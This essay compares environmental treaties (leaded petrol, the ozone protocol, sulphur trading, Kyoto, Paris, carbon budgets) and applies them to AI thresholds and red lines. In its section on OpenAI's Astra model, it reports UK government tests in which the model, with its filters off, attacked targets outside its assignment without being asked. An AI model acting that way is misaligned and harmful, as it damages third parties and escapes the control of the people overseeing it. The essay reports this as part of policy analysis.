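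In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that removing most of the remaining lead from petrol would, in 1986, cost refiners about $600 million and bring benefits of $7.8 billion. Most of the benefits depended on a new and disputed estimate of lead's effect on adults' blood pressure. Without it, the benefits were still about $1.9 billion, nearly half of which came from lower spending on car maintenance. The EPA cut the permitted amount of lead in leaded petrol by about 90% within a year.

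Refiners had other ways to stop engines knocking, so drivers gave up little when leaded petrol was banned. Much of the lead from exhaust settles near roads, so a country that banned it kept most of the benefit and didn't have to wait for a treaty.

These advantages did not help countries with old refineries and few cars with catalytic converters. Few companies made the lead additive, which should have made it easier to control, but the last large producer, Innospec, had a strong reason to keep its remaining customers. In 2010 it pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying its products.

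### CFCs and the ozone layer

Refrigerator makers first adopted CFCs because they were safer than the flammable or toxic alternatives, and other manufacturers later used them in spray cans. When Molina and Rowland predicted that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, doctors had only recently linked ozone loss to skin cancer. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) recounts that an executive of DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, told the US Senate that the theory was "purely speculative". American consumers still cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half before any national law required it. They could easily imagine getting skin cancer, and switching to a different deodorant cost them almost nothing.

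The 1978 ban on CFCs in most spray cans was cheap for the same reason. It reduced American production of CFC aerosols by nearly 95%. The European Community refused to follow. Its industry warned of tens of thousands of lost jobs, and the British government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the world's largest CFC producers. In 1982, after Ronald Reagan became president, members of the US delegation to the ozone talks said they would not have supported the aerosol ban if they had known in 1977 what they knew in 1982. A year later the US government changed course and asked other countries to adopt the same ban, which would cost Americans nothing more.

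Governments agreed to act on ozone depletion before the discovery of the ozone hole was published, contrary to a common account. They signed the Vienna Convention, the first ozone treaty, on 22 March 1985, and *Nature* published the measurements from Halley Bay on 16 May. The convention did not limit CFCs. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 did, and the hole may have helped negotiators agree on it, although scientists had not yet established that CFCs were the cause. The NASA panel that Sunstein credits with helping prepare the way for the protocol did not report until 1988, so it can only have influenced the later, stricter limits.

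DuPont changed its position in 1986 and supported an international limit on CFCs. Sunstein says its reasons remain unclear but suggests several: CFCs were not very profitable, the company cared about its reputation, and it had a better chance than its foreign competitors of selling replacements. It also wanted as many countries as possible to join, since production could otherwise move to those that stayed out. DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, although European officials suspected that American companies had secretly developed them. In 1986 it said it could have some ready in about five years if regulation created a market. DuPont accepted controls before it had a finished substitute, but it needed to expect that one was possible.

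The Americans proposed cutting CFCs by 95%, and the Europeans wanted only to freeze production. They settled on a 50% cut by 1998. In 1990 governments agreed to eliminate the main CFCs, and by then ICI also saw a business opportunity in the replacements.

### Acid rain and sulphur trading

Coal-burning power plants release sulphur dioxide, which can travel hundreds of kilometres and fall as acid rain. In Europe, whether a government acted depended largely on where the sulphur fell. Much of Britain's fell in other countries, including Norway and Sweden, where it killed fish in lakes. Britain resisted controls and stayed out of a 1985 agreement to cut sulphur emissions by 30%. West Germany had resisted too, until scientists reported in the early 1980s that its own forests were dying. In 1983 it required large power plants to remove most of the sulphur from their smoke. Some predictions about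 German forests later proved exaggerated, but fear of damage at home had already changed the policy.

In 1990 the United States set a limit on total sulphur dioxide from power plants and divided it into allowances that plants could buy and sell, each permitting one ton of emissions. Suppose two plants must each cut 10,000 tons, and a ton costs $100 to remove at the first and $500 at the second. If each makes its own cuts, the total cost is $6 million. If the first plant can remove all 20,000 tons at the same cost per ton, the total is $2 million. The second plant might pay the first $300 for each of 10,000 allowances, leaving each plant $2 million better off than without trading.

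Sulphur dioxide emissions from American power plants fell from 15.7 million tons in 1990 to 7.6 million in 2008. In a 2013 review of the programme, the economists Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins reported yearly costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion, well below most early forecasts. Emissions trading was only one reason for the fall. Railway deregulation had made it cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal from Wyoming, so some plants would have switched to it anyway. Some of the cuts followed the government's announcement in 2005 of tighter limits to protect people's health.

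The law's benefits were worth $59 billion to $116 billion a year, and nearly all came from preventing deaths caused by fine particles that form from sulphur dioxide. Legislators had passed it mainly to protect lakes and forests, and learned only later that it was much better value than they had thought.

### Sunstein's comparison of Montreal and Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required rich countries to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. The United States, which had done more than any other country to secure the ozone treaty, signed Kyoto but never ratified it. Using estimates available when the government was making its decisions, Sunstein argues that what Americans expected to gain and lose from each treaty explains much of the difference.

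| US costs and benefits ($ billion) | Montreal, all parties comply | Montreal, US acts alone | Kyoto, all parties comply | Kyoto, US acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 1,373 | 12 | 0 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 | 325 | 325 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 | −313 | −325 |

The ozone figures are from the EPA and are in 1985 dollars, while the Kyoto figures are based on a model by William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer and are in 1990 dollars. The EPA expected uncontrolled CFC use to cause more than 5 million skin cancer deaths among Americans by 2165, and a 50% cut to reduce the number to about 200,000. Kyoto's expected benefits were much smaller because it set no limits for developing countries and required only modest cuts from rich ones. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that it would reduce warming by just 0.03°C by 2100.

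A prisoner's dilemma is a collective-action problem in which each party does better by refusing to co-operate, whatever the others do. Suppose there are *n* identical countries. It costs each of them *c* to cut its emissions, and one country's cut brings a benefit *b* to every country, including itself. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if

b < c < nb

Suppose each of ten countries can cut its emissions at a cost to itself of $30 billion, and each cut brings every country a benefit of $10 billion. A country that acts alone loses $20 billion. If all ten act, each gains $70 billion, but a country that does nothing while the other nine act gains $90 billion, so each is tempted to leave the cuts to the others. If a cut cost only $3 billion, a country would gain $7 billion by acting alone and would have reason to act whatever the others did.

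The United States could spend $21 billion on protecting the ozone layer and gain $1.4 trillion, even if no other country acted. It still wanted a treaty because other countries' emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals were growing. The EPA estimated that half the ozone layer would be gone by 2100 without controls, 49% if only the United States acted, and 1.2% under the Montreal Protocol. Other countries, especially poor ones, saw less benefit in acting alone, and the treaty offered poor countries more time to comply and money to help them do so.

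Sunstein thinks climate change may be a prisoner's dilemma, in which all parties would gain if they all cooperated, and that an agreement including developing countries would benefit the world. But on these figures, the United States would have lost $313 billion under the Kyoto Protocol even if every party had complied, so fear that others would cheat was not the main obstacle. Even with perfect enforcement, the protocol would not have appealed to Americans unless they expected larger benefits or lower costs.

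The size of the gap between the two treaties is less reliable than it looks in the table. Some of it comes from how the economists valued later generations. The EPA counted benefits over nearly two centuries and used a relatively low discount rate, whereas Nordhaus gives much less weight to damage in the distant future. Valuing later generations the same way in both estimates would not remove the basic contrast, because American spending on CFC controls brought large benefits at home and spending on Kyoto's limits would have brought few.

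### Replies to Sunstein

Orszag and Dinan, in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2008), accept that perceived costs and benefits matter but argue that Sunstein's climate figures give too little weight to catastrophe. The model behind those figures treats a possible disaster as a much smaller loss that is certain to happen. But people who buy fire insurance pay more than their average loss to protect themselves against the worst one, and a country might accept expensive emission cuts for the same reason.

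Orszag and Dinan also reproduce estimates from Sunstein's sources that 2.5°C of warming would cause damage equal to 4.9% of national output in India and 2.8% in rich European countries, but only 0.45% in the United States and 0.22% in China. By these estimates, the United States and China, which together produced 35% of the world's emissions in 2000, would lose less than most countries. Sunstein suggests giving China valuable emission allowances to persuade it to join an agreement. Orszag and Dinan reply that the United States would then receive fewer allowances and have to buy more, making the agreement even less attractive to it.

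In *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"* (2008), Magraw disputes that cost-benefit analysis had much influence on American policy towards Kyoto. Magraw, a government official from 1992 to 2001, says that agencies with different duties and values bargained over the policy without agreed figures. He instead blames a Congress hostile to regulation and a Bush administration that disliked international law and had close ties to the oil industry. George W. Bush reportedly told a member of his staff who asked why he would not sign that "it wouldn't be cool". Magraw heard this from three people who were there, though they remembered the exact words differently.

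Magraw also points out that the Senate never voted on Kyoto. Months before the negotiations finished, it voted 95–0 for a resolution opposing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or set no limits for developing countries in the same period. He argues that Kyoto shouldn't be judged by its own small effect on warming, because it was meant to make later agreements possible. Developing countries had refused to accept limits until rich ones showed that they would cut their emissions.

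Magraw's account is persuasive about how officials made decisions, but it explains less well why the two treaties fared so differently. Reagan's government was also hostile to regulation, yet it pushed for the ozone treaty. Every Democrat who voted on the 1997 resolution supported it. Even without reading Nordhaus, senators could see that limits on coal and oil would cost voters more than a new propellant for hairspray. Magraw says that many more activities cause climate change than cause ozone depletion, which makes the expected cost higher and gives more industries a reason to object.

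In *Ozone and Climate* (2006), the sociologist Reiner Grundmann argues that governments agreed on ambitious ozone rules while the science was still uncertain, but achieved much less on climate change despite a broad scientific consensus. He gives more weight to public expectations and pressure from leading countries, and rejects the idea that cost-benefit analysis drove the ozone outcome.

Some of Sunstein's own evidence supports Grundmann, because it shows that economic analysis helped American officials win the argument for a position they already held. A study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers helped settle a dispute within the Reagan administration by finding that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls. But before the dispute was settled, the Senate had already voted 80–2 to ask Reagan to "strongly endorse the United States' original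 position". Sunstein also quotes Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental law and policy, who thought the most important factor was a group of activist American officials who held to an extreme negotiating position for months.

Low costs and large domestic benefits probably explain why the officials could win the argument over ozone, and why their counterparts on climate change found it much harder. They do not explain why anyone raised the issue, or why the agreement came in 1987 rather than five years later. With so few cases, nobody can separate the effect of cost from that of visible harm or a small number of producers. The cases do suggest that a cheap substitute can weaken opposition by lowering the cost to consumers and giving some producers a reason to support the rule.

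### The ozone layer in 2026

Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that supports the ozone treaties. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly because CFCs can stay in the air for a century or more. Chlorine in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by only about a third from its peak around 2000 (Fakti.bg's *The Ozone Hole over Antarctica Reached a Record Size*). Although governments controlled new emissions within a few years, the amount already in the air will take most of this century to return to a safe level.

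The ozone hole that opens over Antarctica each spring was unusually large in 2026. The Ozone Secretariat reports that it averaged 25 million square kilometres at its peak, the seventh largest since satellite records began in 1979. The 2025 average was only 18.7 million, a figure that IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025) attributes to NASA and NOAA. The two averages may cover slightly different periods, but that would not explain such a large increase.

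Scientists attribute the larger hole mainly to the weather. An unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds around Antarctica, trapped cold air in which chlorine destroys ozone. The hole was wide but not exceptionally deep. Ozone above the South Pole fell to 105 Dobson units, compared with a record low of 92 in 2006. The NASA scientist Paul Newman estimates that the hole could have been 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres larger if the air still contained as much of the ozone-depleting chemicals as in 2000 (The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026).

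NASA and NOAA expect the Antarctic ozone hole to recover in the 2070s. The 2022 scientific assessment had projected recovery around 2066 over Antarctica and by 2045 over the Arctic, with the rest of the world recovering sooner, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Industrial emissions may be one reason for the delay. Factories are still allowed to use ozone-depleting substances as raw materials for other chemicals, and Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that the resulting emissions are slowing recovery.

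NOAA has posted the executive summary of the next full assessment, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), and the complete report is due for submission on 31 December. The long-term trend it reports will be a better guide to the treaty's success than either of the last two ozone holes, because the weather made one look like a rapid recovery and the other like a relapse.

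## Numerical targets and budgets as points of agreement

The ozone negotiators settled on a 50% cut in CFCs, though no scientific finding favoured 50% over 45% or 55%. It was a round number between the American and European positions, and each side could expect the other to accept it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling called such a solution a focal point, an option that people converge on because each expects the others to. When he asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York without communicating, most chose Grand Central Station at noon. Climate negotiators have converged on warming limits of 2°C and then 1.5°C, and governments and companies are now trying out numbers for AI.

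### How governments chose 2°C and 1.5°C

In 1975 William Nordhaus observed that warming of more than 2 or 3°C would take the climate outside the range of the past several hundred thousand years. *History of the 2°C climate target* (Randalls, 2010) traces the target to rough rules of thumb like this one, which scientists and economists developed from the 1970s onwards. In 1990 a report from the Stockholm Environment Institute proposed limits of 1°C and 2°C, with much greater risks above 2°C. The 1°C limit already looked unrealistic, so 2°C became the next best choice.

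The 1992 climate convention committed countries to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but did not define the word, as Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* explains. European environment ministers adopted a 2°C limit on warming in June 1996. They also agreed to keep carbon dioxide below 550 parts per million, according to DeSmog (2022). By today's estimates the two limits are incompatible. The IPCC's 2021 range implies that 550 parts per million, almost double the pre-industrial level, would eventually warm the planet by about 2.4 to 3.9°C.

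Barrett and Dannenberg (2013) note that countries first agreed on a numerical limit for warming in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, which refers to "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C. Calling this a scientific view is an overstatement, because scientists can estimate the damage at each temperature, but deciding how much damage is acceptable is a political choice.

Low-lying island states pressed for a 1.5°C limit on warming because they faced losing their land. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, countries aim to keep warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The IPCC compared the two limits in detail only in 2018, when it projected that coral reefs would decline by a further 70–90% at 1.5°C and by more than 99% at 2°C. This is strong evidence that 1.5°C is safer than 2°C, but it does not show that danger begins at 1.5°C.

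### From a temperature to a carbon budget

A temperature limit does not tell anyone how much they can emit. Scientists can convert it into a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide people can still emit while keeping warming below the limit at a stated probability, because warming from carbon dioxide is almost proportional to all the carbon dioxide ever emitted:

Warming from carbon dioxide = k × total emissions

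Each extra tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the last, but as emissions accumulate, the oceans and land absorb a smaller share of them. These effects roughly cancel out. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, use a central value for k of 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes. To find the remaining budget, B, they in effect calculate:

B = (L − W − N) / k − E − F

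L is the temperature limit, W is human-caused warming so far, and N is the further warming expected from other gases and from cleaner air, which reflects less sunlight. E is emissions since the date W applies to, and F allows for feedbacks such as thawing permafrost. For a 1.5°C limit, W is 1.24°C, the average for 2016–2025, and N is 0.10°C. Dividing the remaining 0.16°C by k gives about 356 billion tonnes. People emitted 213 billion tonnes from the middle of that decade to its end, and F is 7 billion, which leaves 136 billion. The published figure, which uses less rounded inputs, is 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, or about three years of emissions at the 2025 rate of 42 billion.

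That budget gives only an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. The table shows how it changes with the probability.

| Chance of staying below the limit | Budget for 1.5°C (billion tonnes) | Years at 2025 emissions | Budget for 1.7°C | Budget for 2°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 210 | 5.0 | 650 | 1,310 |
| 50% | 130 | 3.1 | 500 | 1,050 |
| 67% | 80 | 1.9 | 390 | 860 |
| 83% | 30 | 0.7 | 300 | 690 |

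The remaining carbon budget is less than nine months of emissions if governments want an 83% chance of staying below 1.5°C, and five years if they accept a 33% chance. These percentages reflect only uncertainty about how much warming each tonne of CO₂ causes. Depending on how far people cut methane and other non-CO₂ emissions, the budget could also be about 200 billion tonnes higher or lower, which is more than the central estimate itself.

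New research also changes the budget. In 2021 the IPCC put it at 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020, for the same even chance. People have since emitted about 250 billion tonnes, but the budget has shrunk by 370 billion. The extra reduction is mainly because scientists now expect more warming as reflective air pollution clears. In November 2026 the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) gave a remaining budget of 150 billion tonnes, more than the June estimate, even though emissions had continued. The increase is small compared with the uncertainty, but it would matter a great deal to countries trying to divide the budget between them, which no treaty has done.

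### Why an uncertain threshold undermines co-operation

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested in a laboratory whether fear of a dangerous threshold makes people co-operate. Each player in a group of ten could contribute up to 20 chips to a common pool, ten costing 10 cents each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each member of the group 5 cents, so a selfish player would contribute nothing. But if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before contributing, players could propose a group total and pledge an amount, but the pledges were not binding.

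If each of the ten players contributes 15 chips, the group just reaches the threshold of 150. A player who then holds back a €1 chip saves €1 but loses €15 because the group misses the threshold. Since nobody gains by holding back, the players only have to agree on how much each will give, and an equal split is an obvious focal point. Barrett and Dannenberg found that a known threshold made successful co-operation almost certain, even when players did not know exactly how much they would lose by missing it.

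In other groups, the threshold could be any number from 100 to 200 chips, all equally likely. Within that range, each extra chip reduces the chance of losing €15 by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each player. Including the usual 5 cents, a chip returns 20 cents to its contributor and €2 to the group, but it costs the contributor €1. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports that co-operation collapsed.

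In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would succeed when the range of possible thresholds was narrow and fail when it was wide. Their results strongly supported this. With the payoffs above, the dividing line is a range of about 16 chips, because in a wider range a €1 chip no longer repays the person who gives it. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group succeeded when it knew the threshold. Groups did especially badly when they did not even know how likely each value was, though players who offered early to pay a fair share helped some of them.

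The laboratory experiments cannot predict what countries will do, because players risk only a few euros and have no voters or oil companies to satisfy. But when the threshold was uncertain, players pledged less than they had proposed for the group and then contributed less than they had pledged, which closely resembles climate diplomacy. Agreeing on 2°C gave countries a shared target but left them uncertain about where the danger lies, so each could still expect to gain by emitting a little more.

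### What climate targets have achieved

The United Kingdom put its emissions target into law. The Climate Change Act 2008 requires the government to set a carbon budget, a cap on national emissions, for each five-year period about 12 years in advance. An independent Climate Change Committee recommends the budgets and reports to Parliament on progress every year. The country met its first three budgets, which ran to 2022, and its emissions are now about half their 1990 level.

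Emissions fell partly for reasons other than the act. The 2008 recession and the pandemic reduced them, and a carbon tax and European air pollution rules helped to close coal power stations. The act's effect on planning is clearer. In 2022 and again in 2024, the High Court ruled that the government's plans for meeting later budgets were unlawful, years before the government could have missed those budgets. A distant target with no intermediate caps would have given the court much less to enforce. But Parliament can repeal the act, and in 2025 the Conservative Party promised to do so.

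Globally, countries' promises fall far short of the targets. Greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were equivalent to about 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The UN Environment Programme's latest annual report on the gap, described in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), finds that even a path that temporarily exceeds 1.5°C would require cuts of 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035. If countries kept all their pledges, emissions would fall by 5–8% by 2030 and 11–15% by 2035. According to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), current policies lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, the pledges to 2.6°C, and the pledges plus longer-term net-zero targets to about 2.1°C.

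A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) had projected 2.3–2.5°C of warming under the pledges. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) attributes the worse outlook to the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to upward revisions of past emissions.

UNEP no longer considers it possible to limit the overshoot of 1.5°C to a small margin, and it now compares countries' pledges with a scenario in which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints UNEP's summary, shows that the pledges fall 16 billion tonnes short of this path in 2035, whereas they would have fallen 25 billion tonnes short of the old one. Changing the scenario therefore reduced the gap by more than a third. The change was reasonable because the old path assumed cuts from 2020 that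 never happened, but readers who see only the new number may think countries have made progress.

The return to 1.5°C also depends on removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century and storing it permanently. The Global Carbon Project estimates that new removal methods, not including tree planting, currently offset less than 30 minutes of fossil emissions each year. Even if temperatures fall again, some damage will be permanent. Health Policy Watch quotes UNEP's warning that on low-lying islands "the collapse of habitability has already begun".

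Some critics think distant targets make delay easier. David Victor and Charles Kennel argued in *Ditch the 2 °C warming goal* (2014) that the goal let politicians pretend to act while doing little. In 2021 the climate scientists James Dyke, Robert Watson and Wolfgang Knorr said net-zero targets had encouraged people to "burn now, pay later". Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) criticises UNEP for describing climate overshoot in detail while saying little about phasing out fossil fuels.

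The projections give these critics some support. The 0.7°C difference between current policies and full delivery of every promise depends entirely on action governments have yet to take, and many of the politicians who made the promises will have left office before they fall due. In the targets' favour, emissions growth has slowed from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since 2016. Cheap solar power may explain much of that slowdown, though targets also encouraged governments to subsidise it. The British experience suggests that a distant target is most useful when combined with near-term caps and someone outside the government to check them.

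### Computing thresholds in AI law

The most precise numbers in AI law concern the computing used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. California and New York use 10^26. Developers can estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

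Training a model with 500 billion parameters (the model's weights) on 10 trillion tokens (the pieces of text it learns from) would take about 3 × 10^25 operations. European regulators would presume that the model posed systemic risk, but California's law for frontier developers would not cover it.

Training computation can be measured, and a developer knows before training whether a model will exceed a threshold. But the relationship between computation and danger keeps changing. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations two years later using an eighth of the computation, which would be below California's threshold. Developers can also improve a model by letting it work longer on each question, which adds nothing to the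 training total. Legislators can revise their thresholds, but nobody has found a constant like k that would convert operations into harm. The thresholds determine who must assess and report risks but do not limit total computation.

### Capability thresholds and OpenAI's "Critical" level

Company capability thresholds are tied more directly to the danger. Each is a level of AI ability that is meant to trigger stated safeguards once a model reaches it. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

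On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra the company's first model at that level. Two days later OpenAI began releasing the model to selected organisations, with wider access to follow. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said it would give only a small group of testers the full cyber capabilities.

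The threshold therefore changed how OpenAI handled the model but delayed the release only briefly. The safeguards also matter greatly. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model.

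OpenAI wrote the definition, ran most of the tests and decided when its model had crossed the threshold. Other developers use different levels and tests, so "Critical" at one company has no agreed equivalent at another. The phrase "cannot rule out" also shows how uncertain it is where the threshold lies. A company under competitive pressure can always argue that its model is still just below it, much as players in the experiments could hope that the threshold was low.

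### International red lines

A red line is something that no developer or government may do, whatever the benefit. In 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed several for AI, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026.

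Schelling thought simple prohibitions made good focal points. During a war, "no gas" is easy to understand, whereas "some gas" leaves each side guessing how much the other will tolerate. The clearest AI example is the November 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It needs no number, and both sides would understand what breaking it meant, though an outsider could hardly verify that either country was complying.

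The proposed line on self-improvement is much less clear. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision. People could disagree about whether that is approved assistance or a system well on its way to improving itself. Negotiators would have to decide what counts as approval and how much supervision is enough when people review only a fraction of the work.

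Of the existing AI thresholds, the amount of computation used in training is the closest to being both measurable and shared. It could become a focal point even though it is arbitrary, since the 2°C target was partly arbitrary too. But limiting warming gives countries something they value, whereas a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations may still be dangerous. Thresholds for slow harms are even harder to set. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures, such as the share of national output that goes to AI, that could give governments a common number, but nobody knows at what share people would lose control, or whether such a point exists.

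## Framework conventions followed by protocols

Governments can agree to co-operate on a problem before they agree on specific limits. A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims, creates institutions and requires regular meetings, but leaves specific duties to later treaties called protocols. A government that would refuse to cut emissions may still agree to share measurements and meet every year, so more countries join at the start. The research and meetings may then make binding limits easier to accept, but governments can also take credit for the convention and never agree on a protocol.

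Both the convention and the protocol take time because signing a treaty usually does not bind a country. Its government must also ratify the treaty, often with parliament's approval, and most treaties take effect only after a minimum number of countries have ratified them.

### How the ozone treaties work

The Vienna Convention of 1985 gave countries a framework for co-operating on ozone research, observations and scientific assessments, according to the UN's weather agency (WMO, 2025). It required almost no action on ozone-depleting chemicals. The Montreal Protocol added limits on these chemicals two years later, along with several features that made the limits easier to tighten and harder to avoid.

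The Montreal Protocol's most unusual feature is its adjustment procedure. Countries can tighten the limits on a chemical the protocol already covers by a two-thirds vote, which must include majorities of both developed and developing countries. The change binds every member about six months later, without ratification. Countries have always reached consensus in practice, but a reluctant minority knows that the others could outvote it. In 1990 governments used adjustments to turn the 50% cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

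Expert panels report at least every four years on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and cost of substitutes. Negotiators therefore learn both how much damage a chemical does and where industry can replace it.

The protocol also bans members from trading the controlled chemicals with countries that have not joined. A country that sells $100 million of CFCs a year to each of ten neighbours would lose $100 million in yearly sales by staying out if one neighbour joined, and $1 billion if all ten did. Each new member therefore gives the remaining countries a stronger reason to join.

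The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that used little of the ozone-depleting chemicals an extra ten years to comply. Since 1991, a fund paid for by richer countries has covered their additional costs of complying, with a budget of $965 million for 2024–2026. Every country has now ratified the protocol.

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses this as an example of separate treaties working against each other, since the ozone treaty encouraged the use of gases that climate negotiators wanted to limit. Governments resolved the conflict in 2016 with the Kigali Amendment, which phases HFCs down. It had 164 parties by September 2025, and WMO expects it to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The correction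 came 29 years after the original protocol, but governments could use the existing panels and fund.

### The feedstock exemption

The Montreal Protocol does not limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstocks, or raw materials for other chemicals. Reimann and colleagues explain that this exemption relied on the assumptions that factories would leak only 0.5% of the feedstocks they produced and that production would decline. Instead, reported feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024. The typical leak is now 3.6%, made up of 2.5% during production, 0.5% during distribution and 0.6% when factories convert the feedstock into other chemicals.

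If factories had used 1,000 tonnes of feedstock in 2000, then under the original assumptions they would have leaked 5 tonnes that year and less in later years. Instead, by 2024 they would have been using 2,630 tonnes and leaking about 95 tonnes.

By 2010, countries had phased out the uses of carbon tetrachloride that release it into the air, but atmospheric measurements showed that the world was still emitting tens of thousands of tonnes a year. Old landfills, by-products from making PVC and an estimated 0.5% leakage from feedstock could not account for that much. Scientists eventually raised their estimate of feedstock leakage to 4.3% for this chemical.

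Reimann and colleagues projected the effects of different leakage rates from 2024 onwards. The table gives all emissions as the amount of CFC-11 that would do the same damage. The recovery date is when ozone-depleting chemicals above the middle latitudes return to their 1980 level.

| Feedstock leaks | Emissions in 2050 (thousand tonnes) | Recovery date |
|---|---|---|
| Current rates | 63 | 2073 |
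| 0.5% | 30 | 2066 |
| None | 15 | 2065 |

The exemption would have done little harm if the assumptions behind it had been right, since leaks of 0.5% delay recovery by only a year. Current leak rates delay it by another seven years (range 6 to 11). The projection assumes that growth in most feedstocks stops after 2034. If production of all of them kept growing at recent rates until 2050, the delay would be well over ten years. The Kigali Amendment has contributed to the problem, because some of the growth comes from making the gases that replace HFCs.

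Countries must report how much feedstock they use, and in 1990 they agreed to urge one another to reduce leaks, but nothing limits those leaks. The exemption is part of the protocol's definition of "production", which the quick adjustment procedure cannot easily change, so removing it would probably require an amendment that each country ratifies. Negotiators could have made the exemption expire unless measurements continued to show leaks below 0.5%, and future treaties could do this for any exemption that depends on a forecast.

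### Kyoto and Paris

Climate negotiators copied the two-step design but not the ozone treaty's voting rule. They adopted the framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. Cihon and colleagues note that Kyoto took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. At least 55 countries had to ratify it, including rich countries responsible for 55% of all rich countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36% of those emissions and Russia for about 17%. Once the United States refused to ratify, Kyoto could not enter into force without Russia, because the remaining rich countries accounted for only 47%. Russia used its position to bargain and ratified in late 2004.

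Kyoto's first limits covered 2008 to 2012. In 2012 governments agreed on new limits for 2013 to 2020, but these needed ratification and took legal effect only on 31 December 2020, the last day they covered. Climate negotiators have never agreed on rules for voting on such matters, so they usually need consensus.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 took effect in less than a year because it required much less of countries. They must submit targets and report on their progress, but they choose the targets themselves and have no legal duty to meet them. Cihon and colleagues argue that negotiators weakened the agreement so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval. The United States has since withdrawn twice, so the concession did not secure lasting membership.

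### The tobacco convention

The World Health Organization's tobacco convention, adopted in 2003, contains more specific duties than most framework conventions. Countries must put large health warnings on packets within three years of joining and ban tobacco advertising within five, unless their constitutions prevent it. The convention has more than 180 parties, though the United States has not ratified it.

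The only protocol to the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control concerns smuggled cigarettes, which avoid tax and so undermine one of the best ways to reduce smoking. Governments adopted the protocol in 2012, and it entered into force in 2018. Members must license manufacturers and mark packets so that officials can trace them. Governments that join the convention do not have to join the protocol, and only about 70 parties have done so, far fewer than belong to the convention.

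### Whether treaties change what countries do

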